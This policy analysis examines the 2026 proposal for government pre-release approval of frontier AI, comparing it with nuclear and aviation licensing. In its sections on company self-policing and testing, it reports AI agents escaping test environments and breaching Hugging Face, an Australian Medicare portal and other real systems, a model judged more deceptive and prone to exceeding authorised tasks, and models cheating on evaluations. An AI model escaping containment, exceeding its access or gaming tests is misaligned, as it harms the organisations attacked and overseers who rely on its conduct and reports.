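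Two such experiments came out in early 2026, with different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related computer problems as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory, randomly assigning them AI help or ordinary internet access. The tasks together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance.

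The laboratory trial does not rule out a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. Both studies used models much weaker than those on the market by the end of 2026. The results suggest that AI helps novices a great deal with the knowledge, but whether it helps them with the physical work is unproven.

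Developers have acted on that uncertainty. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. In 2026 Anthropic also shut down attempted misuse in biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). This is evidence that people tried to misuse the model, but there is little in it to show how close anyone came to making a weapon.

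A government examiner could test a model's biological knowledge and how easily users get past its refusals before release. A laboratory trial is harder to fit in. The trial by Hong and colleagues took a whole summer, and by then developers had newer models to sell. Safeguards can also weaken after the examination. AISI reported in October that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive further training by others.

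### Elections

AI could affect an election by persuading voters in one-on-one conversations, or by producing false news and fake supporters in large numbers. Researchers have measured AI's persuasiveness in conversation in large experiments. AISI and academic partners ran the biggest, published in *Science* in December 2025, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training aimed at persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and a well-chosen prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than a model's size or what it knew about the person it was talking to. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

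Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of actual candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canadian and Polish elections, opposition voters shifted by around ten points.

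These are big effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to hold a conversation, and a campaign would have trouble getting millions of uninterested voters to do the same. The experiments also measured stated preferences, not votes. There is strong evidence that chatbots can persuade people who talk to them, but much weaker evidence that they have changed the result of an election.

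Examiners could run a persuasion experiment before a model's release. In its May advice to the White House, ARI proposed adding manipulation and influence operations to the list of things to review. But an approval rule for the largest models would not address much of the problem. If special training and prompts matter more than size, a political operator can tune a smaller model. Disinformation also depends on fake accounts and on platforms that spread it, which an examiner would not see by testing the model.

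### Financial systems

The letter's phrase about "manipulating financial markets" covers several harms: a model could break into a bank or exchange, help run a fraud, or trade in ways that distort prices. The evidence on cyberattacks applies to the first of these. CBINEWS reported that Brett Leatherman, an FBI official, included high-frequency trading and financial networks among the targets that worried his team. Some of the thefts in Anthropic's September account were financial, including millions of payment-card records from one technology provider.

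For a direct test involving money, Anthropic collected 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview successfully attacked every one it tried. But the model may have seen accounts of some of these thefts in training, and cryptocurrency contracts have fewer protections than a stock exchange.

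Most of the evidence on market manipulation itself concerns other kinds of AI. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which traders used self-teaching algorithms. The algorithms learned to collude for higher profits, although they were not told to and could not communicate. They were far simpler than a frontier model, and the harm came from several of them trading together, so an examiner testing one model alone would probably miss it. Of the dangers the letter names, market manipulation has the least evidence that frontier models in particular are responsible.

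### The military

The signers mentioned risks to "national defense capabilities" but did not specify them. An enemy could use a model against American forces or their suppliers, or the armed forces could rely on a model that makes mistakes.

There is good evidence of the first, mainly from spying. The suspected Russian group that Anthropic described targeted Ukrainian officials and the makers of military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component manufacturers, stole the software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. American suppliers could face something similar, since the defence industry also uses the controllers in the August advisory. Officials also suspect Iran of disrupting refrigeration in shops on US military bases, although nobody has established that AI was involved.

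The evidence on military reliance is largely expert opinion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) interviewed 32 experts about new technology and nuclear security. Its advisers worried that keeping a human in charge of nuclear decisions might be necessary but not enough, because AI could corrupt the information the human relies on. Anthropic has written that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted by Amnesty International USA), although it has a commercial interest in selling to the Pentagon. A general test before release would not show whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, because reliability depends on the weapon, the data and the conditions of battle. The armed forces would have to test the finished system themselves, and they can already refuse to buy it.

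### What a test before release would miss

Hacking is the danger that examiners can measure best, but the results depend on how much computing they give a model. AISI caps the computing for each model so that it can compare results over time. When it removes the cap, the best models succeed so often that it can no longer calculate the length of task they can handle. Mythos Preview also improved so sharply between two versions that an approval of the first could be out of date by the second. Examiners also have to watch for cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber evaluations.

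Data & Society, a research institute that favours regulation, objected in *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) to relying on a single laboratory check of models labelled "frontier". It noted that CAISI itself had called monitoring after release crucial. Anthropic's records of how its models were misused give the objection some support. The attackers it caught between December 2025 and August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious use of Mythos or Fable, apart from one attempt to copy a model by training on its output.

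Supporters of approval can read this as proof that restricted access and strong safeguards work. Opponents can reply that attackers do not need the best models, so a rule covering only those models would not affect most current crime. Both are probably right, but the signers were most worried about harms much worse than data theft, and the strongest models matter more for those harms.

### How far companies police themselves

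Anthropic's voluntary limit on Mythos Preview is the best evidence against the signers' second premise, since it meant giving up general sales of the company's strongest model. But OpenAI was less restrictive with GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable by 30 April, about three weeks later. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available, whereas Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, described a release to selected partners on looser terms than Anthropic's. OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable, since Epoch AI later judged that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was much better at writing exploits, and that GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Still, the two companies reached different decisions from similar test results, and no one outside them had the authority to decide which was right.

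In September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also held back a model, cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI policed itself as defenders of self-policing say companies should, accepting some disadvantage in a competitive market. The cancellation followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had twice got into other people's systems.

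The better-known case became public in July. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment without human direction and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CBINEWS, the model did this to complete a security evaluation. ARI (2026) and its co-signers told Trump they "could not have asked for a clearer warning shot". They wanted an investigation with independent auditors, though they credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently.

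In the other breach, in June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is evidence against self-policing whether OpenAI knew and kept quiet or took months to notice. The two cases suggest that outsiders hear about a failure when the company is ready to tell them.

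Neither case straightforwardly supports what the letter asked for. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it. ARI had anticipated this problem in May, when it suggested that the government also look at how companies use powerful models internally. An examiner could at least catch a model's tendency to attack without permission before its release. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

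Government testers can also lose control of a model. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters, as it does to find out what a model can do. It later traced an unauthorised attack on a software supplier to Anthropic's Mythos 5. An approval agency would have to run the same kind of tests, perhaps many more of them, and would need better containment than AISI had, even though AISI is one of the world's most experienced testing bodies.

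The case for outside approval therefore cannot rest on officials being more careful than engineers. The signers also gave a reason that depends less on anyone's record. Gizmodo quotes them as writing that "no private corporation should have unilateral authority" to release technology that could profoundly affect national security. On that view, the decision about Mythos Preview should not have been Anthropic's alone, even though Anthropic judged well.

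## How nuclear and aviation approval works, and what it would mean for AI

If the government decided when a developer could release a frontier model, it would need a procedure for doing so. The Humans First letter cited two precedents with such procedures, the control of nuclear materials and the certification of aircraft.

Controls on nuclear materials mostly determine who may hold a dangerous substance. The AI equivalent would be a rule about who may hold a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that are needed to run the model. The signers instead asked for the government to approve a complicated product before its release, and the licensing of nuclear reactors is a closer precedent for that.

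### Licensing a reactor

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a five-member federal body, both to build a commercial nuclear power plant and to operate it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes to approval. Under the older one, the company first applies for a construction permit. It submits a safety analysis report with the reactor's design, site data, and an account of possible accidents and the features that would prevent them or limit the harm.

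NRC staff check whether the application is complete enough to review and then compare it with the regulations. They look at earthquake risk, the surrounding population, radioactive discharges, emergency plans and the company's technical competence, among other things. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, does its own review. The Atomic Energy Act also requires a public hearing before the NRC issues the permit. A lawyer and two technical specialists conduct the hearing, and members of the public can petition to take part as full parties.

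The company then needs an operating licence. It submits a final safety analysis covering the finished design and the plant's operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee carry out a new review, and people whose interests the licence might affect can ask for another hearing.

Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and, on conditions, operation. The application must list the inspections, tests and analyses the company will perform and the results that count as a pass. The NRC lets the reactor start only after verifying that the company has met those criteria. It can also certify a standard design for 15 years, so later applicants do not have to argue the same points again. On both routes, the NRC oversees the plant for as long as it runs.

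The company has to show that its plant meets the rules, and it needs a first permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before construction. The Humans First signers asked for approval only before deployment, when the developer has already built the model and may have been using it internally.

Trump thought the nuclear system was much too slow. A year before the letter, he signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In it he complained that companies had completed 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two authorised since had entered commercial operation. He gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one could keep running, and he capped the hourly fees it could recover from applicants to make it keep to these deadlines.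 He also told it to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to cut its advisory committee to the minimum the law allows.

The NRC spent much of 2026 carrying this out. A rule that made its mandatory hearings more flexible took effect on 15 May (NRC, 2026), the same day the signers sent their letter. In October it set a target of about a year for most contested hearings, which had often taken several years (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November it narrowed the advisory committee's work to novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

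The signers were therefore recommending nuclear approval as a precedent while Trump was loosening it. Even so, he set deadlines for the NRC's decisions but left it the power to reject applications, and the October rule did not change the standards that applicants must meet. Some specialists still object. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, link weakening long-established nuclear safety practices to possible public exposure to radiation.

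### Certifying an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues three kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate approves a factory's ability to build that design repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

Most of the approval work goes into the type certificate. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the manufacturer and the agency first settle which rules the design must meet. If existing rules do not cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions intended to provide the same level of safety. The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each regulation, specifying the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show compliance. After the FAA accepts the plans, the manufacturer builds prototypes, which the FAA inspects, and flies them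 under FAA oversight. The manufacturer must fix any problems before it gets the certificate.

Several of the detailed aviation rules would be useful for AI. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a manufacturer may not alter an aircraft between showing that it complies and submitting it for FAA tests, unless the agency agrees. An AI developer could similarly be barred from changing the version under examination. An applicant that shows compliance is also entitled to a certificate unless the FAA finds something that makes the aircraft unsafe, so the agency cannot refuse simply because officials dislike the company.

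Before issuing a production certificate, the FAA audits the factory and its quality controls. The holder can then get airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds without submitting further proof for each one, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Once aircraft are in service, manufacturers must report certain failures within 24 hours of confirming them, and the FAA can issue airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct an unsafe condition.

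Of the three certificates, only the type certificate has a close counterpart in AI. A developer can copy a model perfectly, so there is no risk of manufacturing errors. But the same model can be much more or less dangerous depending on its safeguards, the tools it can use and the computing power it runs on. An approver would therefore have to specify the configuration it had approved. A developer that removed a safeguard or added a powerful tool would no longer be offering the approved product.

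### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to confirm on its behalf that parts of a design comply. These employees know the aircraft well, but the company under examination pays their salaries.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a design it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted differently, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings set it off repeatedly on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not recover, and the crashes killed 346 people.

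The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames both the company and the regulator. In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, the two problems at the centre of both crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them properly, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and judged the result "catastrophic"; federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA about this, and did not. The committee also documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own safety specialists.

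The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both had followed the established process. It also found that the arrangement did not give the delegated employees enough independence.

A panel of outside experts nevertheless defended delegation. According to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, the panel called the certification process effective, credited it with helping to make American aviation the safest in the world, and opposed dismantling it. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that a later panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and that the agency accepted them all.

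An AI approver would probably have to delegate some of its work to developers, because they understand their models better than anyone else and CAISI is small. The MAX case suggests that the approver would at least need enough expertise to challenge a developer's tests and a legal right to see all the results, including unfavorable ones. Without these, a developer could still police itself, as the signers feared, but with the government's endorsement.

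### What an approval system has to settle

The nuclear and aviation systems both specify what needs approval, what standard it must meet, who tests it, who decides, how long the decision may take, how to challenge it, and what happens when the product changes. The passages of the letter that Axios, Gizmodo and the Washington Examiner published address only the first of these, with the phrase "potentially dangerous frontier AI systems". The signers wrote that they supported "proposed policies" of this kind, which left the design to others.

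Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent the White House one such design on 11 May, four days before the letter. The table compares it with the existing systems.

| | Reactors | Aircraft | May 2026 proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Commercial nuclear power plants | Designs, production and individual aircraft | Frontier models from developers above a spending or revenue threshold |
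| Safety standard | NRC regulations | FAA regulations, with special conditions for novel features | Methods and benchmarks that NIST and CAISI have yet to develop |
| Tester | The company, with checks by NRC staff and an expert committee | The manufacturer, with checks by the FAA and its delegates | CAISI in at least an advisory role, possibly with national laboratories and outside researchers |
| Decision-maker | The NRC | The FAA | Not named; eventually a dedicated agency |
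| Deadline | 18 months for a new reactor, under the 2025 order | Applications for airliners last five years, with extensions | None |
| Challenge | Public hearings | A compliant applicant is entitled to a certificate | No appeal, but rules on conflicts of interest and audits |
| Later changes | Licence amendments | An amended certificate, or a new one for extensive changes | No separate rule for updates, but incident reporting |

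The threshold would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous 12 months, and frontier developers with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue. ARI targeted companies because a frontier system's abilities come partly from computing and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A threshold based on the model alone could soon be obsolete. ARI borrowed the approach from Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. It would exempt small firms, even one that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

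ARI wanted reviewers to examine models' cyber abilities and their ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It suggested also considering other dangers, including models that copy themselves, acquire resources or undermine human oversight. To enforce the reviews without waiting for Congress, it proposed limiting federal contracts to companies that had completed one and received a "greenlight for release." A company willing to lose its government customers could still release a model without approval. That threat would have been weak against Anthropic, which the Defense Department had already largely shut out of federal contracts. ARI therefore also wanted Congress to create an office in the Commerce Department with the power to impose civil penalties.

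AI companies published designs too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's specified the preemption of state laws in much more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods or assessing bodies. Eight days after OpenAI published its design, Anthropic, one of the companies the signers distrusted, adopted their comparison and proposed a testing regime modelled on the FAA's. On 3 June the Future of Life Institute (2026) called for a mandatory review in which the government could block any system that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. Officials would still have to decide how much risk was unacceptable.

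Academic work on licensing AI predates the letter. Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that governments would need safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. Researchers later borrowed the idea of a safety case from industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it and the regulator looks for flaws, much as with a reactor's safety analysis.

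*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make for a model's safety: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, the controls around it would prevent one, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or other, credible AI systems judge it to be safe. Incapacity is the easiest of the first three to test, but developers are losing it as an argument for cyberattacks, since Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. For a model like that, an approver would have to judge whether the safeguards will hold, which is harder because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

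### How many models would be under review

The size of an approval body would depend on how often developers release models and how long each review takes. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The draft order the White House was considering in May would have given the government access to models for 90 days before release.

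If models arrive at a steady rate, the average number under review equals that rate multiplied by the length of each review. Six models in three months is two a month, so with 90-day reviews, an average of six models would be under review at once. With the 30-day period in the order that Trump eventually signed, the average would be two. With the 18-month limit for reactors, it would be 36, and developers would have replaced many of those models before the government approved them.

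These are averages, and releases often come in clusters. If developers submitted all six models in the same week, six reviews would be under way at once, even if each took only 30 days.

A shorter review reduces the delay for developers, but it requires fewer examiners only if they do less work. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough examination takes 600 working days of specialists' time. A 90-day review contains about 60 working days, so each model needs ten specialists, and six models under review at once need 60. A 30-day review contains about 20 working days, so each model needs 30 specialists, and two models at once also need 60.

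CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If all of them came after its first agreements with developers in August 2024, it was doing about two a month, the same rate at which Chilson's models arrived. But a voluntary evaluation can be narrow, and CAISI did not have to defend a refusal. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, considered it an open question whether CAISI had the resources to review every model that might be waiting. Some work, such as the summer-long laboratory trial with novices, is also hard to speed up by adding people.

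### Practical objections and the replies

Any approver would struggle without an agreed measure of safety. In July, after officials had restricted and then cleared models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Londoño (2026) complained in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes approval systems. Supporters can reply that nuclear regulators have managed with an unsettled standard for decades. The NRC has licensed reactors even though it assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk, an assumption Trump called unscientific in his 2025 order. But the NRC can at least measure a dose, whereas a model's test results depend on how much computing power the examiners give it. An approver could more plausibly set a standard for a few specific dangers, such as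 breaking into networks, than for safety in general.

Developers also update their models constantly. Fully reviewing every update would multiply the workload, but a single permanent approval would soon be out of date. Aviation rules scale the review to the change, and a manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate the design almost from the beginning. An AI approver could similarly allow minor fixes if the developer gives notice, and re-examine a model after substantial new training or the removal of a safeguard. The 737 MAX, the twelfth variation on the original 737, shows how this approach can go wrong. The Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended that the FAA update its rule on changed products, and still lists that recommendation as unfinished. Deciding which updates are minor would be harder in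 AI, because a modest amount of extra training can greatly change a model's abilities.

An approval rule that applies at release does not prevent harm a model causes earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepted this in its May guidance, which cited the unauthorised access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had never released to the public, and called checks before release "necessary but insufficient". ARI proposed that companies also report incidents and near misses, whether or not they had released the model, which would resemble the 24-hour rule for aircraft defects. A stricter rule, modelled on the nuclear construction permit, would require approval before a developer trains a model or uses it internally. That would catch problems sooner, but before training, examiners would have no model to test and would have to judge the developer's plans and precautions. In July, ARI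 and its co-signers complained that the government still had only a limited view of what frontier models could do.

The hardest cases are open-weight and foreign models. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, but no regulator could recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Review before release is therefore more valuable for American open-weight models, because the government cannot prevent their spread afterward. It does much less about foreign ones. The FAA can accept another country's certification of an aircraft if the two governments have an agreement, but no similar agreement covers Chinese AI models. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, predicted in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities within six months. Supporters of approval can answer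 that the government could still restrict American companies from hosting or selling unapproved foreign models. That would protect some customers from an unsafe product, but a foreign attacker could use the model anyway. A larger dispute within Trump's coalition is whether an American rule would also help China overtake the United States.

Large companies might come to control the body that approves their models. They have most of the expertise and can afford long applications, while a smaller competitor may run out of money waiting. ARI's threshold would exempt the smallest firms, and ARI also wanted academics and independent research organisations to advise the government alongside experts from the leading companies. These measures would help, but Boeing gained too much influence over the FAA even though the FAA was a long-established agency with its own engineers. This kind of capture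 can also happen without an approval rule. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged that even the voluntary draft would allow the government to pick winners and losers, because it would let officials help choose "trusted partners" for early access.

Regulators can also be too slow. In his 2025 order, Trump accused the NRC of prolonging reviews because it charges applicants by the hour. Congress could avoid that incentive by funding the agency that approves AI models from general taxes or by having it charge a fixed fee.

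People on both sides worry about political misuse. Londoño expects officials with a veto would punish companies they disliked, and thinks the danger is greater for AI than for most products because people use it to express themselves. ARI proposed that reviewers withdraw from a case if their part of the government was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company. In May 2026 that rule would have excluded the Defense Department from reviewing Anthropic's models. ARI also wanted audits by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and a public catalogue of methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details.

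Londoño concedes that an approval system created by Congress would have advantages over informal White House pressure, because officials would have to publish their reasons and companies could appeal. Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist, draws a similar contrast between the Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions companies can challenge in court, and the National Security Agency, which would have tested models in secret under the draft order. These safeguards therefore depend largely on whether the power comes from a law or from the president alone. The signers asked Trump for an executive order, and ARI warned that the next administration could easily reverse it.

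## Why Trump's supporters disagree about AI regulation

In the Humans First letter, Trump's allies asked him to take a side in a dispute that had divided his coalition since the summer of 2025. In January 2026 Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent for the conservative Daily Signal, told Steve Bannon that four groups were competing for the president's attention on AI. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) identifies one group as the tech accelerationists, led by Marc Andreessen, and reports that the other three had united against them.

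In The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, Tim Estes, whose company uses AI to make the internet safer for children, listed three groups: populists who want to protect blue-collar jobs, pro-family conservatives, and people worried about Chinese influence in AI. He said that together they made up more than 80% of Trump's base. Bannon still considered the accelerationists by far the strongest coalition on paper, because of their roots in the White House.

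### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists first point to what AI is already doing for the economy. In a March 2026 letter that Independent Women published, about 30 free-market and industry groups credited Trump's approach with nearly $3 trillion of AI investment. They thought activists were spreading fear in state legislatures and keeping Americans from tools that could improve their schooling and lower their medical bills.

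David Sacks had made a similar argument about safety in August 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote (Fortune, 2025), arguing that AI had not spiralled out of control and that companies were competing vigorously. If he was right, an approval rule would guard against a danger that had not appeared. But he wrote this eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence about models with new abilities.

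Sacks also distrusts the companies that ask for regulation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Fortune (2025). He meant that Anthropic was frightening officials into writing rules that would hold back start-ups. He discussed the same strategy with Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz in a16z's podcast *David Sacks* (2025), where they called open-source AI America's secret weapon. Open-source developers have particular reason to fear an approval rule, because officials may be slow to approve a model that nobody can recall once it is published.

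People on both sides of this argument have money at stake. AlterNet's *'Tech bros out of control'* quotes a New York Times count of 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys".

Many accelerationists also distrust the safety movement because they see it as left-wing, and Sacks blames "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy for Americans' fear of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he supported this claim with polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The polling doesn't establish that the foundation's grants caused this gap, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

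### The race with China

The accelerationists' most influential argument is about China. They expect the country that leads in AI to gain lasting economic and military power, and they think China is close enough behind the United States to overtake it. They argue that American rules slow only American companies, so each rule helps a hostile government catch up. Vice President JD Vance said in July 2025 that "if we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders" (Fortune, 2025). At Davos in January 2026, Sacks warned that the United States could lose the race through pessimism (Fortune, 2026).

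How much an approval rule would help China depends on how long each review takes. AISI found that on cyber tasks, the leading open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail closed models by four to seven months. A 90-day review would use up roughly half of that lead, and a 30-day review much less. The review would delay release, not research, since a developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one. The company would lose revenue and its customers would wait, but its engineers would not fall behind by the same amount. Accelerationists can reply that reviews tend to get longer, and the history of nuclear licensing supports them.

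Kremer gave a different answer in The Washington Times (2026) five weeks before the letter. She wrote that the people who say regulation would let China win also want to sell China the computer chips it needs to win. She was accusing them of bad faith, which does not show that regulation is harmless, but her argument does suggest another way to stay ahead, by slowing China down. Many Republicans support that idea. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI hardware and software, the widest gap between the parties on any question in the poll.

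Another possibility is an agreement with China. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted a week before the letter, 77% of 750 Republican voters supported having Trump negotiate one. The question included the claim that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules", so respondents were judging a negotiation on the assumption that it would succeed.

### The populist and religious case

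Kremer began her article by writing that the billionaires who silenced Trump after the 2020 election and removed people who questioned the official account of COVID-19 now expected to speak for his movement. She then wrote that Trump supporters at the Conservative Political Action Conference in Dallas had told her they worried about huge data centres in their communities, rising electricity prices, and the loss of jobs that had given people dignity and supported families. She also raised the harm chatbots had done to children, and mentioned cyberattacks, terrorism and loss of control only briefly.

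Bannon is more concerned about the tech industry's power. He told the New York Times that "the tech bros are out of control" and were leading the White House towards a "technocratic oligarchy". In late 2025 the Daily Herald described a growing group of Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who thought AI's rapid growth could undermine the party's appeal to working people. Some of them wanted rules to prevent job losses, protect teenagers from chatbots and limit increases in electricity bills.

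Religious conservatives have a more basic objection. Estes said the pro-family side treats human dignity as the foundation for everything else, including economic freedom. Kahn reports that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of false god. Forecasts of economic growth will not persuade people who believe this.

The populists are angry about censorship, but if the approval law they want is loosely written, officials could stretch it to cover political speech. Unless the law sets tight limits, its supporters would have to trust every future administration more than they trust Silicon Valley.

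The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* tries to satisfy both camps. It warns that heavy regulation could let the Chinese Communist Party dominate the century, and that rapid AI development without safeguards could expose children to a flood of pornography and displace workers on a large scale. It proposes cheaper energy and faster permits for industry, age checks for chatbots, and disclosure of companies' safety tests and the values they build into their models. Disclosure would give the public more information about frontier models without letting the government block their release.

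### Where they disagree about facts and where about values

Some of the dispute is about facts that better evidence could settle. The venture capitalist David Friedberg, who hosts a podcast with Sacks, said in July 2025 that AI was "not destroying jobs", but nine months later Kremer wrote that Americans were watching their work disappear. Employment data could show which of them is closer to the truth. In March, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, but that is a measure of opinion and cannot settle the question. The two sides also disagree about how far ahead of China the United States is, how much a review would cost, and whether safety rules would protect large companies from competition.

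Trump's supporters would still disagree about regulation even if they agreed on the facts. If Friedberg proved that AI creates more jobs than it destroys, Kremer could still object that a new job in another city does not replace the work that held a town together. If a review did delay the United States by three months, they would still disagree about whether the added safety was worth the delay.

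In May, Politico (2026) asked Trump's voters to choose between prioritizing safe and well-regulated AI, even if China developed it faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even if that meant fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who do not identify with MAGA, 54% chose safety. MAGA voters split 42% to 42%.

Voters who identify with MAGA worry less about AI than Trump's other voters do, which is a problem for Bannon and Kremer, who claim to speak for the movement. MAGA voters were also less likely to expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates (42% compared with 51%). In a Fox News poll, 57% of MAGA Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 53% of all Republicans and 43% of all voters. Estes's estimate that more than 80% of the base opposes the accelerationists does not fit these figures. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may explain part of the difference,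 since his most loyal supporters have the most reason to follow his lead.

### The fight over state laws

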